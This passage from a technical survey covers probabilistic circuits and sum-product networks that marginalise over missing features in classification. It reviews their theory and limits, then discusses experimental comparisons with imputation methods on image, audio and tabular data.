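The factor P(d₁, …, d_N) is a table of M^N probabilities. With the 32 components they used, 16 patches would need about 10^24 entries, far too many to store. They therefore allow only tables they can compute with a manageable number of sums and products, using known ways of factorising tensors (multidimensional tables).

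Their simpler factorisation corresponds to a shallow network, and a recursive version to a deep one. The deep network alternates between weighted sums over the channels at each position and products over neighbouring positions, which replace the convolution and pooling layers of an ordinary convolutional network. The pooling windows don't overlap, which makes the products decomposable, and the weights of each sum add to 1. Sharir and colleagues prove that if one draws the weights of a deep network at random, with probability 1 a shallow network needs exponential size to represent the same distribution.

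All classes share one network, which has a separate output for each class. Training minimises the average of

−log P(y | x) − log P(x).

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second rewards the network for modelling the inputs well. The network computes with logarithms because multiplying many small probabilities directly would produce numbers too small for a computer to represent.

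The number of channels in each layer controls which dependencies the network can capture. Sharir and colleagues used few channels in the early layers and many in the later ones for handwritten digits, where distant strokes matter more than fine detail. They used more channels in the early layers for photographs of toy objects, which differ in finer detail.

### Random sum-product networks

In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) pick a structure at random instead of searching for a good one. Their algorithm splits the features into two random halves, splits each half again, and continues to a chosen depth. It repeats this several times with new random splits. Each of the smallest groups of features gets several leaf distributions, and each larger group gets several sum nodes. A product node joins each possible pair of nodes from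 the two halves, so two halves with ten nodes each produce 100 products. At the top, one sum node per class combines the products from all the repetitions.

They train the weights and leaves like those of any neural network, by minimising

λ × cross-entropy + (1 − λ) × negative log-likelihood per feature.

Cross-entropy is the average of −log P(y | x), and the negative log-likelihood measures how badly the model describes the inputs within their classes. Training optimises only for classification when λ = 1 and only for the joint distribution when λ = 0.

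This choice matters for missing features because, with λ = 1, training does not push the circuit towards the right feature distribution. Its marginals could then be computed exactly and still be misleading, as with the two naive Bayes models that agreed on every complete input.

Peharz and colleagues also adapt dropout, a standard method against overfitting that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. To drop an input feature, they set that feature's leaves to 1, which marginalises it out. Training a circuit this way exposes it to features missing completely at random, even if the training data were complete, so a test with deleted features is no longer a case where features are missing only at test time. They can also apply dropout at the sum nodes by setting a random subset of each node's inputs to 0.

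### Decision trees and random forests

In *Joints in Random Forests*, Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020) convert an existing decision tree classifier into a circuit. Each split becomes a sum node, with weights equal to the shares of training cases that went down each branch. Each leaf becomes a distribution over the features and the class, fitted to the training cases that reached it and limited to the region defined by the splits above it.

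Their example is a tree trained on 100 cases with two classes, 0 and 1:

| End point of the tree | Training cases | Cases in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ = 0 | 40 | 40 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ = 1 | 40 | 30 |

Suppose a new case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ is missing. The program C4.5 sends 20% of the case to the end point for x₂ > 0.5 and 80% to the one for x₂ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ = 1, so it puts the probability of class 1 at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The circuit also takes account of how common x₁ = 1 is at each end point. If none of the 20 training cases with x₂ > 0.5 had x₁ = 1, observing x₁ = 1 rules out that end point, and the probability of class 1 is 0.75. If all 20 had x₁ = 1, the end points for x₂ > 0.5 and for x₂ ≤ 0.5 with x₁ = 1 have weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and the probability is

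0.4 × 0.75 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.50.

The original tree did not need to record these frequencies, since a complete case always ends up at a single point.

If the features and the class are independent at each end point, the circuit makes the same predictions as the original tree on complete inputs, provided it gives the input a probability above zero. The same holds for a random forest when all its trees are converted, so users can add marginalisation without changing how the forest classifies complete inputs. Correia and colleagues also try a more flexible version that lets the features influence the class at the end points, but its predictions on complete inputs may differ from the original's. To keep marginals exact, they use either independent features or small circuits at the end points.

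They prove that, with enough training data, the converted trees approach the best possible classifier for every set of observed features. The proof assumes MAR and conditions similar to those in earlier proofs for ordinary decision trees. Nearest-neighbour imputation has no such guarantee. In their counterexample, the class is 1 whenever x₂ differs from its average given x₁ by more than a tiny amount. It nearly always does, so always predicting 1 would rarely be wrong. But when x₂ is missing, nearest-neighbour imputation with enough data fills in almost exactly that average, so the classifier predicts 0 and is nearly always wrong.

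### What circuits give up

The structural conditions limit what a circuit of a given size can represent. A large enough circuit can approximate any distribution, but it may have to be exponentially large. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, showed that each extra layer of depth enlarges the set of distributions that smooth, decomposable circuits can capture efficiently. They also found simple distributions that such circuits can't approximate without exponential size. Peharz and colleagues reply that this example is somewhat academic, and that leaves covering several features would avoid the problem.

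Relaxing the structure can make exact marginals hard to compute. *Sum-Product-Quotient Networks* (2017) adds division to the sums and products, which allows some distributions to be represented exponentially more compactly. The model can still compute the probability of a complete input, but it can no longer sum out missing features efficiently.

Some of the limits apply to every model with fast marginals, not just to circuits. Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that finding an approximation with fast marginals to an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard, even if the two distributions may differ by up to 0.25 in the probability they assign to any event.

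Their proof starts with a logical formula and adds a binary variable, Y. The target distribution gives equal probability to every combination of values in which Y = 1 and the formula is true, and to one extra combination with Y = 0. If the formula has no solution, only the extra combination remains, so P(Y = 1) is 0. If it has any solutions, P(Y = 1) is at least 0.5. The marginal P(Y = 1) from an approximation with an error below 0.25 would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

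Leland and Choi show that an approximation of the whole distribution can have a small overall error and still give marginals that are off by an arbitrarily large factor. A classifier that divides one small marginal by another could therefore do badly on patients with rare combinations of symptoms.

In practice, circuits perform worse than other neural networks on many modelling tasks. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with Transformers, the networks used in large language models, at predicting the next token of a sequence. It identified two causes of the gap. First, a circuit predicts by averaging a limited number of probability distributions, which makes it hard to produce the sharply peaked predictions that language needs. Second, most practical circuits combine features in a fixed order, while a Transformer can connect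 different positions for each input.

To test the effect of the fixed order, they built two artificial data sets, one in which tokens depended on nearby tokens and one in which they depended on distant ones. A circuit with the right order had a loss of about 3.15 on each, close to the Transformer's 3.02 (lower is better). With the wrong order, the loss doubled to about 6.3. Joining circuits with different orders under one sum node keeps the marginals exact. This reduced the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on a mixture of the two data sets, but brought no improvement on English text from the Penn Treebank. These experiments did not involve classification or missing features, but a circuit that describes its inputs poorly will also average over the wrong completions when features are missing.

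As circuits grow to include more mixture components, they become harder to optimise and gains in likelihood level off, according to *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026).

Speed depends on the implementation as well as the number of connections. In 2018, Peharz and colleagues found that their random networks ran about ten times slower than ordinary neural networks of similar size, which they blamed mainly on their simple code. Sharir and colleagues reported run times similar to those of convolutional networks, because their circuits access memory in the same regular way. Sum-product networks with irregular structures are harder to run efficiently on graphics processors.

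### Why most neural generative models can't do this

Many neural networks model a distribution of inputs without being able to sum out an arbitrary set of features. An autoregressive model, for example, predicts the features one at a time in a fixed order:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

If x₃ is missing, one can drop the last factor, but x₁ appears in all three factors, so if it is missing, one has to run the network for every possible value of x₁ and add up the results. Twenty missing binary features at the start of the order would require about a million runs. Researchers have trained networks to handle many orders at once, but Peharz and colleagues object that there are so many possible orders that this training can only be approximate.

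A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses a neural network to turn a random code into a distribution over inputs. If the features are independent given the code, as they are in many such models, it is easy to drop a missing feature for any one code. But the probability of the observed features is an average over all codes, which generally can't be computed exactly because the neural network is part of the integral. Even for complete inputs, users normally compute only a lower bound on the probability or estimate it by sampling.

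A generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns random codes into inputs, but it generally gives no probability for a particular input, so there is nothing to sum. Normalising flows, which transform simple random numbers by reversible steps, give exact probabilities for complete inputs, but their marginals still require an integral over a complicated function. All of these models can produce samples, and with further approximations some can produce plausible completions of an input. Averaging a classifier's predictions over these completions only estimates the expected prediction.

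### Are circuits the only way?

Nearly every known model of binary features with fast exact marginals can be rewritten as a compact circuit of sums and products. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that some functions with fast marginals have no compact circuit with a multilinear output, assuming that #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. Multilinear means that no variable appears with a power above 1. Because only the final output has to meet this condition, the result covers a broader class of circuits than the smooth, decomposable ones above.

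The proof uses the fact that such circuits can do more than marginalise. They can also give the total probability of all inputs with a certain number of ones. In class A of the worked example, one can replace each leaf by its probability of a 1 times a symbol *t*, plus its probability of a 0. The circuit then computes

0.7 × (0.9t + 0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.1t + 0.9)² = 0.57t² + 0.18t + 0.25.

The coefficients show that both features are 1 in 57% of cases, exactly one is 1 in 18%, and neither is in 25%.

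Broadrick and colleagues then constructed a function for which marginalising is easy but this kind of counting is #P-hard. The function is 1 if the inputs satisfy a list of parity constraints and 0 otherwise. Each constraint fixes whether a small group of variables contains an odd or even number of ones. After filling in the observed values, one can solve the remaining constraints like a system of linear equations. If they don't contradict one another, each independent constraint halves the number of solutions, so counting the independent constraints gives the marginal. A compact circuit for this function would also make it easy to count solutions with a given number of ones, which the assumption rules out.

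So there may be models with exact marginals that are more compact than any known today, although a list of parity constraints is far from a useful model of images or patients. Leland and Choi's result would still apply to such models, because it covers any model whose marginals can be computed quickly.

Broadrick and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction, for a more demanding task called virtual evidence. This task multiplies the probability of each feature value by any chosen weight, for example to account for a sensor reading that is only partly reliable. If this can be done quickly for a function with all choices of weights, the function has a compact circuit. The proof assumes an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for ordinary computers.

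## Experiments that delete pixels and sound samples

An exact marginal helps a classifier only if it improves predictions. Researchers usually test this by deleting part of an image or recording and counting the classifier's errors. They choose the missing rate, know the missingness mechanism and can give every method the same partial inputs. Most of these experiments use MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Its ten classes are about equally common, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time.

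### Convolutional circuits against older methods

Sharir and colleagues call their convolutional circuits tensorial mixture models. They first tested them on pairs of digits, training on 300 complete images of each digit and then setting *n* non-zero pixels of every test image to zero. They compared them with a linear classifier by Ofer Dekel and Ohad Shamir, who had improved on Globerson and Roweis's method of preparing for deleted features. Unlike the tensorial mixture models, the linear classifier had to be given *n* in advance and trained separately for each value. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all pairs of digits.

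| Non-zero pixels deleted | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.9% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.1% | 89.2% | 80.9% | 70.2% |
| Tensorial mixture model | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 93.9% | 87.1% | 76.3% |

The joint model lost 22 percentage points and the linear one lost 28, in a task where guessing scores 50%. Much of that loss was unavoidable because many of the images in the last column were blank. An MNIST digit has only about 150 non-zero pixels on average, and the experimenters deleted all of them if an image had fewer than *n*. The only clue in a blank image is that digits with little ink, such as 1, are more likely to end up blank.

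Only pixels with ink could disappear, so these gaps are MNAR and marginalisation is not guaranteed to be optimal. A classifier given the mask could recover most of the digit's shape from the positions of the gaps alone, which marginalisation ignores.

The main experiments used all ten digits and small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. The training images were complete. At test time, Sharir and colleagues either deleted each pixel with a fixed probability or blanked out rectangles at random positions. No method could be tuned in advance to a particular kind of gap or missing rate.

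They compared the tensorial mixture model with a convolutional network, filling in the network's missing pixels in five ways. Two methods filled them with a constant, either zero or the mean. The other three used generative models to search for the most probable completion, and one of these was an early diffusion model. Imputation worked well only when few pixels were missing. The tensorial mixture model beat every other method they tried, though they did not run all of them on both data sets.

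Two other joint models did worse than the tensorial mixture model. One could only approximate its marginals. The other, a sum-product network with the structure Poon and Domingos used, computed its marginals exactly, so exactness can't explain the whole advantage.

A simple nearest-neighbour vote scored better than most of the other methods, which suggests that those methods were weak. It compares the observed pixels of a test image with the same pixels of every training image, then takes the most common class among the five closest. It needs no imputation or training, but searching the whole training set for each new image is slow.

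The training also favoured the tensorial mixture model. To prevent overfitting, Sharir and colleagues trained their model with random regions of the image marginalised out, but the convolutional network had no such training. They found that this helped only when few pixels were missing. Their rules also excluded convolutional networks trained on simulated gaps, which would have been the most obvious comparison.

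They ran a smaller test on TIMIT, a set of recorded speech. The task was to name the speech sound in the middle of a 256-millisecond window of raw audio. A convolutional network and a tensorial mixture model both scored 78% on complete recordings. With half of the audio samples missing at random, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tensorial mixture model, marginalising | 63% |
| Convolutional network with audio inpainting | 48% |
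| Convolutional network with mean imputation | 34% |

Audio inpainting, a technique for restoring damaged recordings, recovered 14 of the 44 points that the network lost with mean imputation. Mean imputation suits sound especially poorly. A sound wave swings around zero, so its mean is close to zero, and filling in the mean makes the wave drop to zero at about 2,000 random moments in every window. The network's training recordings contained nothing like that. Marginalisation's 15-point lead over inpainting is therefore better evidence for it than its lead over mean imputation, but Sharir and colleagues describe these experiments as limited and report no result for a network trained on audio with gaps.

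### Training at one missing rate and testing at another

In a separate experiment on images, they did train such networks. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and gave every MNIST training image a fresh random mask. The network received the image with zeros in the gaps, plus a second image that served as a missingness indicator for every pixel. This worked much better than zeros alone. The table gives the accuracy on test images with scattered missing pixels.

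| Gaps in training | 25% missing at test | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of pixels | 98.9 | 97.8 | 78.9 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| 50% of pixels | 99.1 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 | 12.9 |
| 75% of pixels | 98.9 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 56.4 | 16.7 |
| 90% of pixels | 97.6 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 89.0 | 71.0 | 21.3 |
| 95% of pixels | 95.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 30.5 |
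| Random share of pixels | 98.7 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 29.6 |
| Random rectangles | 98.2 | 95.7 | 83.2 | 54.7 | 35.8 | 17.5 |

With 90% of the pixels missing at test, the network trained with 25% missing reaches 32.4% accuracy and the one trained with 90% missing reaches 89.0%. Both have the same architecture and receive about 78 pixels per image. At least 56.6 points of the first network's loss in accuracy therefore come from its training rather than from a lack of information in the pixels.

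Training with too many pixels missing lowers accuracy much less than training with too few missing. The network trained with 95% of pixels missing still scores 95.7% when only 25% are missing at test time. The best result at that test rate comes from training with 50% missing.

The network trained at random missing rates works well across different test rates, even though Sharir and colleagues concluded that purely discriminative classifiers can't generalise to every kind of gap. It stays within 1.5 points of the best network at each test rate up to 90%, and within 3.5 points at 95%. A user who doesn't know the missing rate in advance can therefore train one network on many rates and lose little accuracy.

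Changing the shape of the gaps between training and testing reduces accuracy more. When 90% of the pixels are missing at scattered positions, a network trained on images with random rectangles removed reaches 54.7% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for one trained with scattered pixels removed. A rectangle leaves the strokes around it intact, while scattered deletion breaks up every stroke, so the network has to recognise digits from different evidence. Part of the difference may be due to the deletion rate, since overlapping rectangles may seldom have covered 90% of a training image.

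In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) continued training NVAE, a large variational autoencoder, on images with half of their pixels missing at random. The model could then partly restore images with 70% of their pixels missing, but not images missing their right half or their centre. The extra training also made it much worse at modelling complete images. The experiment tested restoration, not classification.

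Training on inputs with random gaps has since become a method in its own right. *Knockout* (2024), for example, replaces random features with placeholder values during training so that a single network learns to approximate the marginal predictions.

### Exact sums over a poor model

In 2018, Peharz and colleagues tested how much a good model of the features matters. They kept a circuit's structure fixed and varied how well it described its inputs.

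They took the random sum-product network with the best validation accuracy on MNIST and trained copies of it for another 20 passes through the data, each with a different value of λ. Setting λ = 1 trains only for classification, and lower values put more weight on modelling the images. They then deleted between 0 and 99% of the pixels in each test image at random, and the sum-product networks marginalised over the missing pixels. For comparison, they tested a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, with the missing pixels set to zero, as in dropout.

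On complete images, the best circuit and the best perceptron were almost equally accurate, at 98.19% and 98.32%. The circuit with λ = 0.2 was slightly less accurate, at 97.58%, but its accuracy fell slowly as pixels were removed, and it was far more accurate than the perceptron when over 60% of pixels were missing. The circuit with λ = 1 was about as vulnerable to missing pixels as the perceptron.

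Both circuits computed their marginals exactly, but this brought no gain when the distribution was badly fitted. The two circuits differ only in their last 20 passes of training, so comparing them shows the value of a good feature model more clearly than comparing either with the perceptron.

The circuit with λ = 0.2 may seem to have been trained mostly to model images, but that depends on the units. Peharz and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the number of pixels. Without that division, its weight relative to the classification loss is

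0.8 / (0.2 × 784) ≈ 0.005.

Sharir and colleagues do not divide by the number of pixels, and they chose a weight of 0.01 for MNIST by cross-validation. So the two groups used similar mixtures. A small weight can still have a large effect, because the log-likelihood of an image sums contributions from all 784 pixels.

The perceptron was a weak baseline. The background in MNIST is zero, so setting a missing pixel to zero erases any ink there, and Peharz and colleagues did not try imputing missing pixels from the surrounding ones. Both models also ignored the positions of the pixels, so scrambling every image in the same way would not have changed their performance. A convolutional network trained on images with missing pixels, like the LeNet above, would have been a stronger baseline. Both models had the option of input dropout during training, with the rate chosen by cross-validation, so either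 may have been trained with missing pixels.

### A circuit trained with and without gaps

*SLASH* (Skryagin, Stammer and colleagues, 2021) ran the same comparison under both training conditions. SLASH is a programming language that combines logical rules with neural networks or probabilistic circuits. In the task, the system must learn to recognise single digits from pairs of MNIST images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. Accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly.

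They compared SLASH, using a circuit that marginalises over missing pixels, with an earlier system called DeepProbLog, whose convolutional network treats missing pixels as black background. On complete images the neural system scored 98.49% and the circuit 95.39%. The results with missing pixels are averages over five runs:

| Missing rate at test | Neural, trained with gaps | Circuit, trained with gaps | Neural, trained on complete images | Circuit, trained on complete images |
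|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.73 | 97.67 | 79.94 | 72.20 |
| 80% | 76.07 | 96.72 | 31.60 | 44.20 |
| 90% | 69.15 | 94.85 | 16.94 | 29.60 |
| 97% | 32.46 | 82.57 | 12.33 | 17.60 |

Under test-time deletion (the last two columns), the neural system is more accurate with 50% missing, and the circuit is more accurate with 80% or more missing. The neural system's lead at 50% may be due to chance, because the standard deviations across runs were 7 points for the neural system and 12 for the circuit. The circuit's lead at 80% is clearer, but its accuracy there is only 44%.

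Training on images with missing pixels raised the circuit's accuracy from 72% to 98% at a missing rate of 50%, and from 44% to 97% at 80%. A joint model that fitted the digits well would not have needed this, so the circuit trained on complete images was evidently a poor model of them. It scored lower on complete images than the other circuit did on images with 50% or 80% of their pixels missing. Similarly, the circuits built by Peharz and colleagues stayed below 97% on complete MNIST images without dropout, and the best reached 98.19% with it. Training with missing pixels seems to prevent circuits from overfitting, which is a separate benefit from being able to marginalise.

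When both systems trained with gaps, the circuit led by 21 points at 80% missing and by 26 at 90%. But the neural system's results varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 and 29 points, which suggests that some of its runs failed to learn the task. The LeNet in the earlier table that trained and tested at 90% missing scored 89.0%, compared with the neural system's 69%. Its labels were the digits rather than their sums, and it received an indicator for each missing pixel. Much of the neural system's shortfall is therefore probably due to its indirect labels and its treatment of gaps as background. The circuit's 94.85% is still higher than LeNet's score, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

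### Small images and newer imputers

MNIST is an easy test of missing features because scattered deletion leaves traces of every stroke, so LeNet can still recognise 89% of digits from a tenth of their pixels. Accuracy could fall much faster as features are removed from a table of medical measurements. Scattered deletion is still a common test. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) deletes 10% to 90% of pixels at random, and its networks adjust the missing pixels while they work out the class. They converge so slowly on partial images that the experiment runs 600,000 inference steps, whereas a circuit needs one pass.

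The imputation methods in the older experiments are also dated. In *An AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling Approach for Arbitrary Conditional Inference*, Liu and Wong (2026) trained a convolutional network on complete MNIST digits, then cut 5 × 5 pixel holes in the test images at six levels of damage. The network scored 99.14% on complete digits, 95.13% at the lowest level of damage and 65.60% at the highest.

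They filled in the missing pixels with a separate generative model, also trained on complete digits, which represents each image by a code of ten numbers that a neural network turns back into pixels. For each damaged image, the model draws 5,000 codes that fit the visible pixels and sets each missing pixel to the average of the values those codes produce. The same convolutional network then scored between 96.6% and 98.8% without retraining, better than with mean imputation or MICE.

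Imputation could therefore repair most of the damage in this experiment. The holes were small, though, as six of them cover at most 19% of the image. Liu and Wong did not compare their method with a joint classifier, so the result doesn't show whether marginalisation would have done even better. It does show that when zero or mean imputation fails, this is weak evidence against imputation in general.

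Better reconstructions do not always improve classification. Liu and colleagues object to imputing missing features in a separate step because the imputer's training objective may differ from the classifier's. Braun and colleagues found, using a variational autoencoder on MNIST, that replacing missing pixels with the mean instead of zero improved reconstructions but lowered classification accuracy.

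### Circuits as encoders

Braun and colleagues also introduced an autoencoder that combines a probabilistic circuit with a neural network. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then reconstructs the image from it. In theirs, the circuit models the pixels and the embedding jointly. When pixels are missing, the circuit marginalises over them and draws an embedding that fits the remaining pixels. The neural network then turns the embedding into a full image.

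Most of their experiments measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original, and their circuits had the lowest average error on all eight image data sets. They also trained a logistic regression to predict the class from the embedding. Its accuracy on MNIST was 88.32% with complete images and averaged 86.85% over missing rates from 0 to 95%. They trained the autoencoder only on complete images, so the deletion happened at test time.

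Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but it started low for MNIST, where logistic regression on the raw pixels scores about 92%. The embedding has 64 numbers, and the autoencoder learned it without class labels.

In another experiment, they trained circuits to imitate existing variational autoencoders, using only images the autoencoders generated. The table compares each circuit with the autoencoder it learned from, which was given zeros in place of missing pixels. "With gaps" is again the average over missing rates from 0 to 95%.

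| Data set | Autoencoder, complete | Circuit, complete | Autoencoder, with gaps | Circuit, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.12 | 90.39 | 27.49 | 87.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.02 | 81.04 | 30.30 | 79.41 |
| CIFAR (small colour photographs) | 47.14 | 38.62 | 33.53 | 37.66 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.92 | 23.98 | 36.38 | 22.93 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 6.60 | 2.97 | 5.54 | 2.97 |

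On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the circuits are a few points less accurate than the autoencoder on complete images but about 50 or 60 points more accurate on partial ones. On CIFAR, their advantage on partial images is only four points. On SVHN and ImageNet, the autoencoder is more accurate even when the missing pixels are set to zero.

The circuit's accuracy on SVHN barely changes when pixels are missing, but it is low even on complete images. Always answering "1" would score nearly as well, because about a fifth of the SVHN test images show that digit. The circuit's recovery ratio (accuracy with missing pixels divided by accuracy on complete images) is 0.96, against 0.64 for the autoencoder, but the autoencoder classifies far more of the incomplete images correctly.

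## Experiments that delete columns from tables

The columns of a table usually share less information than the pixels of an image, so losing a few can reduce accuracy far more. Decision trees also compete well with neural networks on tables, and they respond differently to substitute values. Except where noted, researchers in the experiments below trained models on complete data and deleted features only at test time.

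### Copying a logistic regression into a joint model

Naive conformant learning, the method of Khosravi and colleagues, starts from a trained logistic regression and finds a naive Bayes model that gives the same output for every complete input. When features are missing, the method marginalises over them in the naive Bayes model.

This is possible because naive Bayes has more parameters than logistic regression. With *n* binary features and two classes, a logistic regression has *n* + 1 weights, while a naive Bayes model has 2*n* + 1 probabilities. To match a feature's weight, the naive Bayes model only needs the right ratio between the odds that the feature is 1 in the positive class and the same odds in the negative class. The logarithm of this ratio must equal the weight. In model A of the earlier example, the odds for x₁ are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in the positive class and 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 in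 the negative class, so the weight is ln(4 / 0.43) = 2.23. In model B the odds are 1.5 and 0.16, which give almost the same ratio and weight.

That leaves one free probability per feature. Khosravi and colleagues choose these probabilities to make the feature values in the training data as likely as possible. They write the search as a geometric program, a type of optimisation problem that can be made convex, so a solver can find the best solution efficiently.

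The method was tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and three tables. Covtype has 581,000 patches of forest in seven classes, Adult has 49,000 people in two income classes, and Splice has 3,000 DNA sequences in three classes. Every column was converted to yes-or-no features, a logistic regression was trained on complete cases, and test features were deleted completely at random.

The results for the tables are weighted F1 scores. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's cases that the classifier finds). The weighted score is the average over all classes, with each class weighted by its number of cases.

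| Data set and method | 20% missing | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype, naive conformant learning | 66.1 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 51.7 |
| Covtype, mean imputation | 64.0 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Adult, naive conformant learning | 83.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 73.5 |
| Adult, mean imputation | 82.9 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 70.7 |
| Adult, minimum imputation | 81.7 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Splice, naive conformant learning | 93.3 | 87.2 | 76.6 | 59.1 |
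| Splice, mean imputation | 91.8 | 82.3 | 66.2 | 45.7 |

The lead over mean imputation grows with the missing rate. It is largest on Splice, where it rises from 1.5 points at 20% missing to 13.4 at 80%. Splice was the only one of the five data sets where logistic regression did not beat an ordinary naive Bayes classifier on complete inputs. This suggests that the naive Bayes assumption of independent features fits Splice unusually well, so other tables may benefit less.

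On Adult with 80% missing, filling every gap with the feature's lowest value scores 76.0, as does filling every gap with its highest value, while marginalising scores 73.5. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about three quarters of the people in Adult belong to the lower income class, and always predicting that class would score about 66.

The predicted probabilities give a different ranking. Khosravi and colleagues used cross-entropy (lower is better) to compare each method's probabilities with those the logistic regression gave when every feature was present. On Adult with 80% of features missing, naive conformant learning scored 46.6, minimum imputation 59.6 and maximum imputation 114.5. Maximum imputation had the worst probabilities of any method, although it tied for the best F1 score. On Splice with 80% missing, mean imputation's probabilities were slightly closer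 to the originals (92.3 against 94.0), although its F1 score was 13 points lower.

The main weakness of the experiment is that every imputation method tried at these missing rates fills in a constant. They tested MICE, which predicts missing features from the observed ones, only with 1% of features missing, where it did about as well as mean imputation, and then dropped it because it was too slow. The results therefore show that marginalisation beats filling in a constant, but not that it beats good imputation.

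An ordinary naive Bayes classifier is another alternative, since it can marginalise without copying a logistic regression. On the four data sets where logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes with complete inputs, naive conformant learning kept its advantage over naive Bayes until 40% of the features were missing. Beyond that point, copying the logistic regression brought no clear benefit.

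### Forests against stronger imputation

Correia and colleagues compared their generative forests, which are random forests converted into probabilistic circuits, with imputation methods that use the observed columns. They tested them on 21 data sets of 500 to 45,000 cases. Every method used the same forest of 100 trees, so any differences in the results come from how each method handled missing values.

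Two of the competing methods are built into decision trees. With surrogate splits, training gives each split a list of backup splits on other features that divide the cases in a similar way. If the main feature is missing, the tree uses the best available backup. Friedman's method, from 1977, instead follows both branches and combines the results, much as C4.5 does. The other three methods impute the missing values, using the mean, the seven nearest neighbours or missForest.

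The average accuracies over the 21 data sets, with 30% of values missing, work out as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generative forest, independent features at the end points | 82.5% |
| Generative forest, small circuits at the end points | 82.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour imputation | 81.9% |
| missForest imputation | 81.1% |
| Surrogate splits | 78.9% |
| Friedman's method | 77.6% |
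| Mean imputation | 76.4% |

One of the two generative forests came first on 14 of the 21 data sets. However, the simpler version leads nearest-neighbour imputation by only 0.6 points on average, and almost half of that lead comes from a single data set of board-game positions. Correia and colleagues report an average gain of more than 3% over nearest-neighbour imputation when they plot accuracy across missing rates. Most of that gain must come from rates well above 30%, which fits the theory that imputation does harm mainly when the missing values are uncertain.

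The gap of almost five points between generative forests and Friedman's method is more informative. Both follow every branch the case could have taken, but only the generative forest has a model of the features, so the gap measures the value of that model.

The effect of a more flexible feature model varied by data set. Replacing independent features with small learned circuits raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.7% on a robot-navigation data set, but lowered it from 91.1% to 85.7% on Splice and from 87.4% to 83.0% on another DNA data set. Correia and colleagues also tried joining all the trees under one sum node. The resulting joint model was slightly less accurate than averaging the trees' separate predictions, but clearly better than nearest-neighbour imputation.

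Conference reviewers liked the idea in the paper by Correia and colleagues but wanted more experiments. One reviewer noted that nobody had studied how the forest's settings affected the results. Fully grown trees leave very few training cases at each leaf, so there is little data to learn a feature distribution from. The same reviewer asked for comparisons with MERCS, a forest that learns to predict every column from the others, and with the best existing methods for missing values. Correia and colleagues replied that they had not claimed to beat the best methods. Reviewers also asked about cutset networks, an earlier kind of tree-shaped circuit, but the available programs either did not support missing data or ran too slowly. Another concern was the computation needed to learn so many distributions.

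Whole columns can also be missing because the trees were trained on another site's data. In *Mind the Missing Split*, Tajabadi and Heider (2026) consider hospitals that pool their random forests without sharing patient records. If one hospital measures glucose and the other measures insulin, each receives trees that split on a feature it does not record. The simplest solution is to train only on the columns both hospitals have, but this discards useful information.

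Tajabadi and Heider propose three alternatives. The first ignores any tree in which the patient's path reaches a split on an unavailable feature. The second picks a branch at random, with probabilities equal to the shares of training cases that took each branch, and skips trees where this would happen too near the top. The third predicts the missing feature from the shared ones and raises the probability of choosing the more likely branch by an amount that depends on how far the prediction lies from the split's threshold. In a broad range of scenarios on nine data sets, their methods did better than both the shared-columns forest and forests trained at a single site. Like a generative forest, the third method uses the patient's observed values to weight the branches, but it follows only one branch per tree.

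### Records that contain lists

Many records don't fit into a table with a fixed number of columns. A file describing a molecule, for instance, may list any number of atoms, each with its own list of bonds. *Sum-Product-Set Networks* (Papež, Rektoris and colleagues, 2024) extended circuits to such data by adding a "set" node, which treats the elements of a list as independent draws from the same distribution. The node multiplies the probability of the list's length by the probabilities of its elements, with a correction because their order doesn't matter.

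Marginalisation still takes one pass. If a whole list is missing, the distribution over each possible element integrates to 1 and the probabilities of the possible lengths add up to 1, so the set node outputs 1, as the leaf for a missing feature does.

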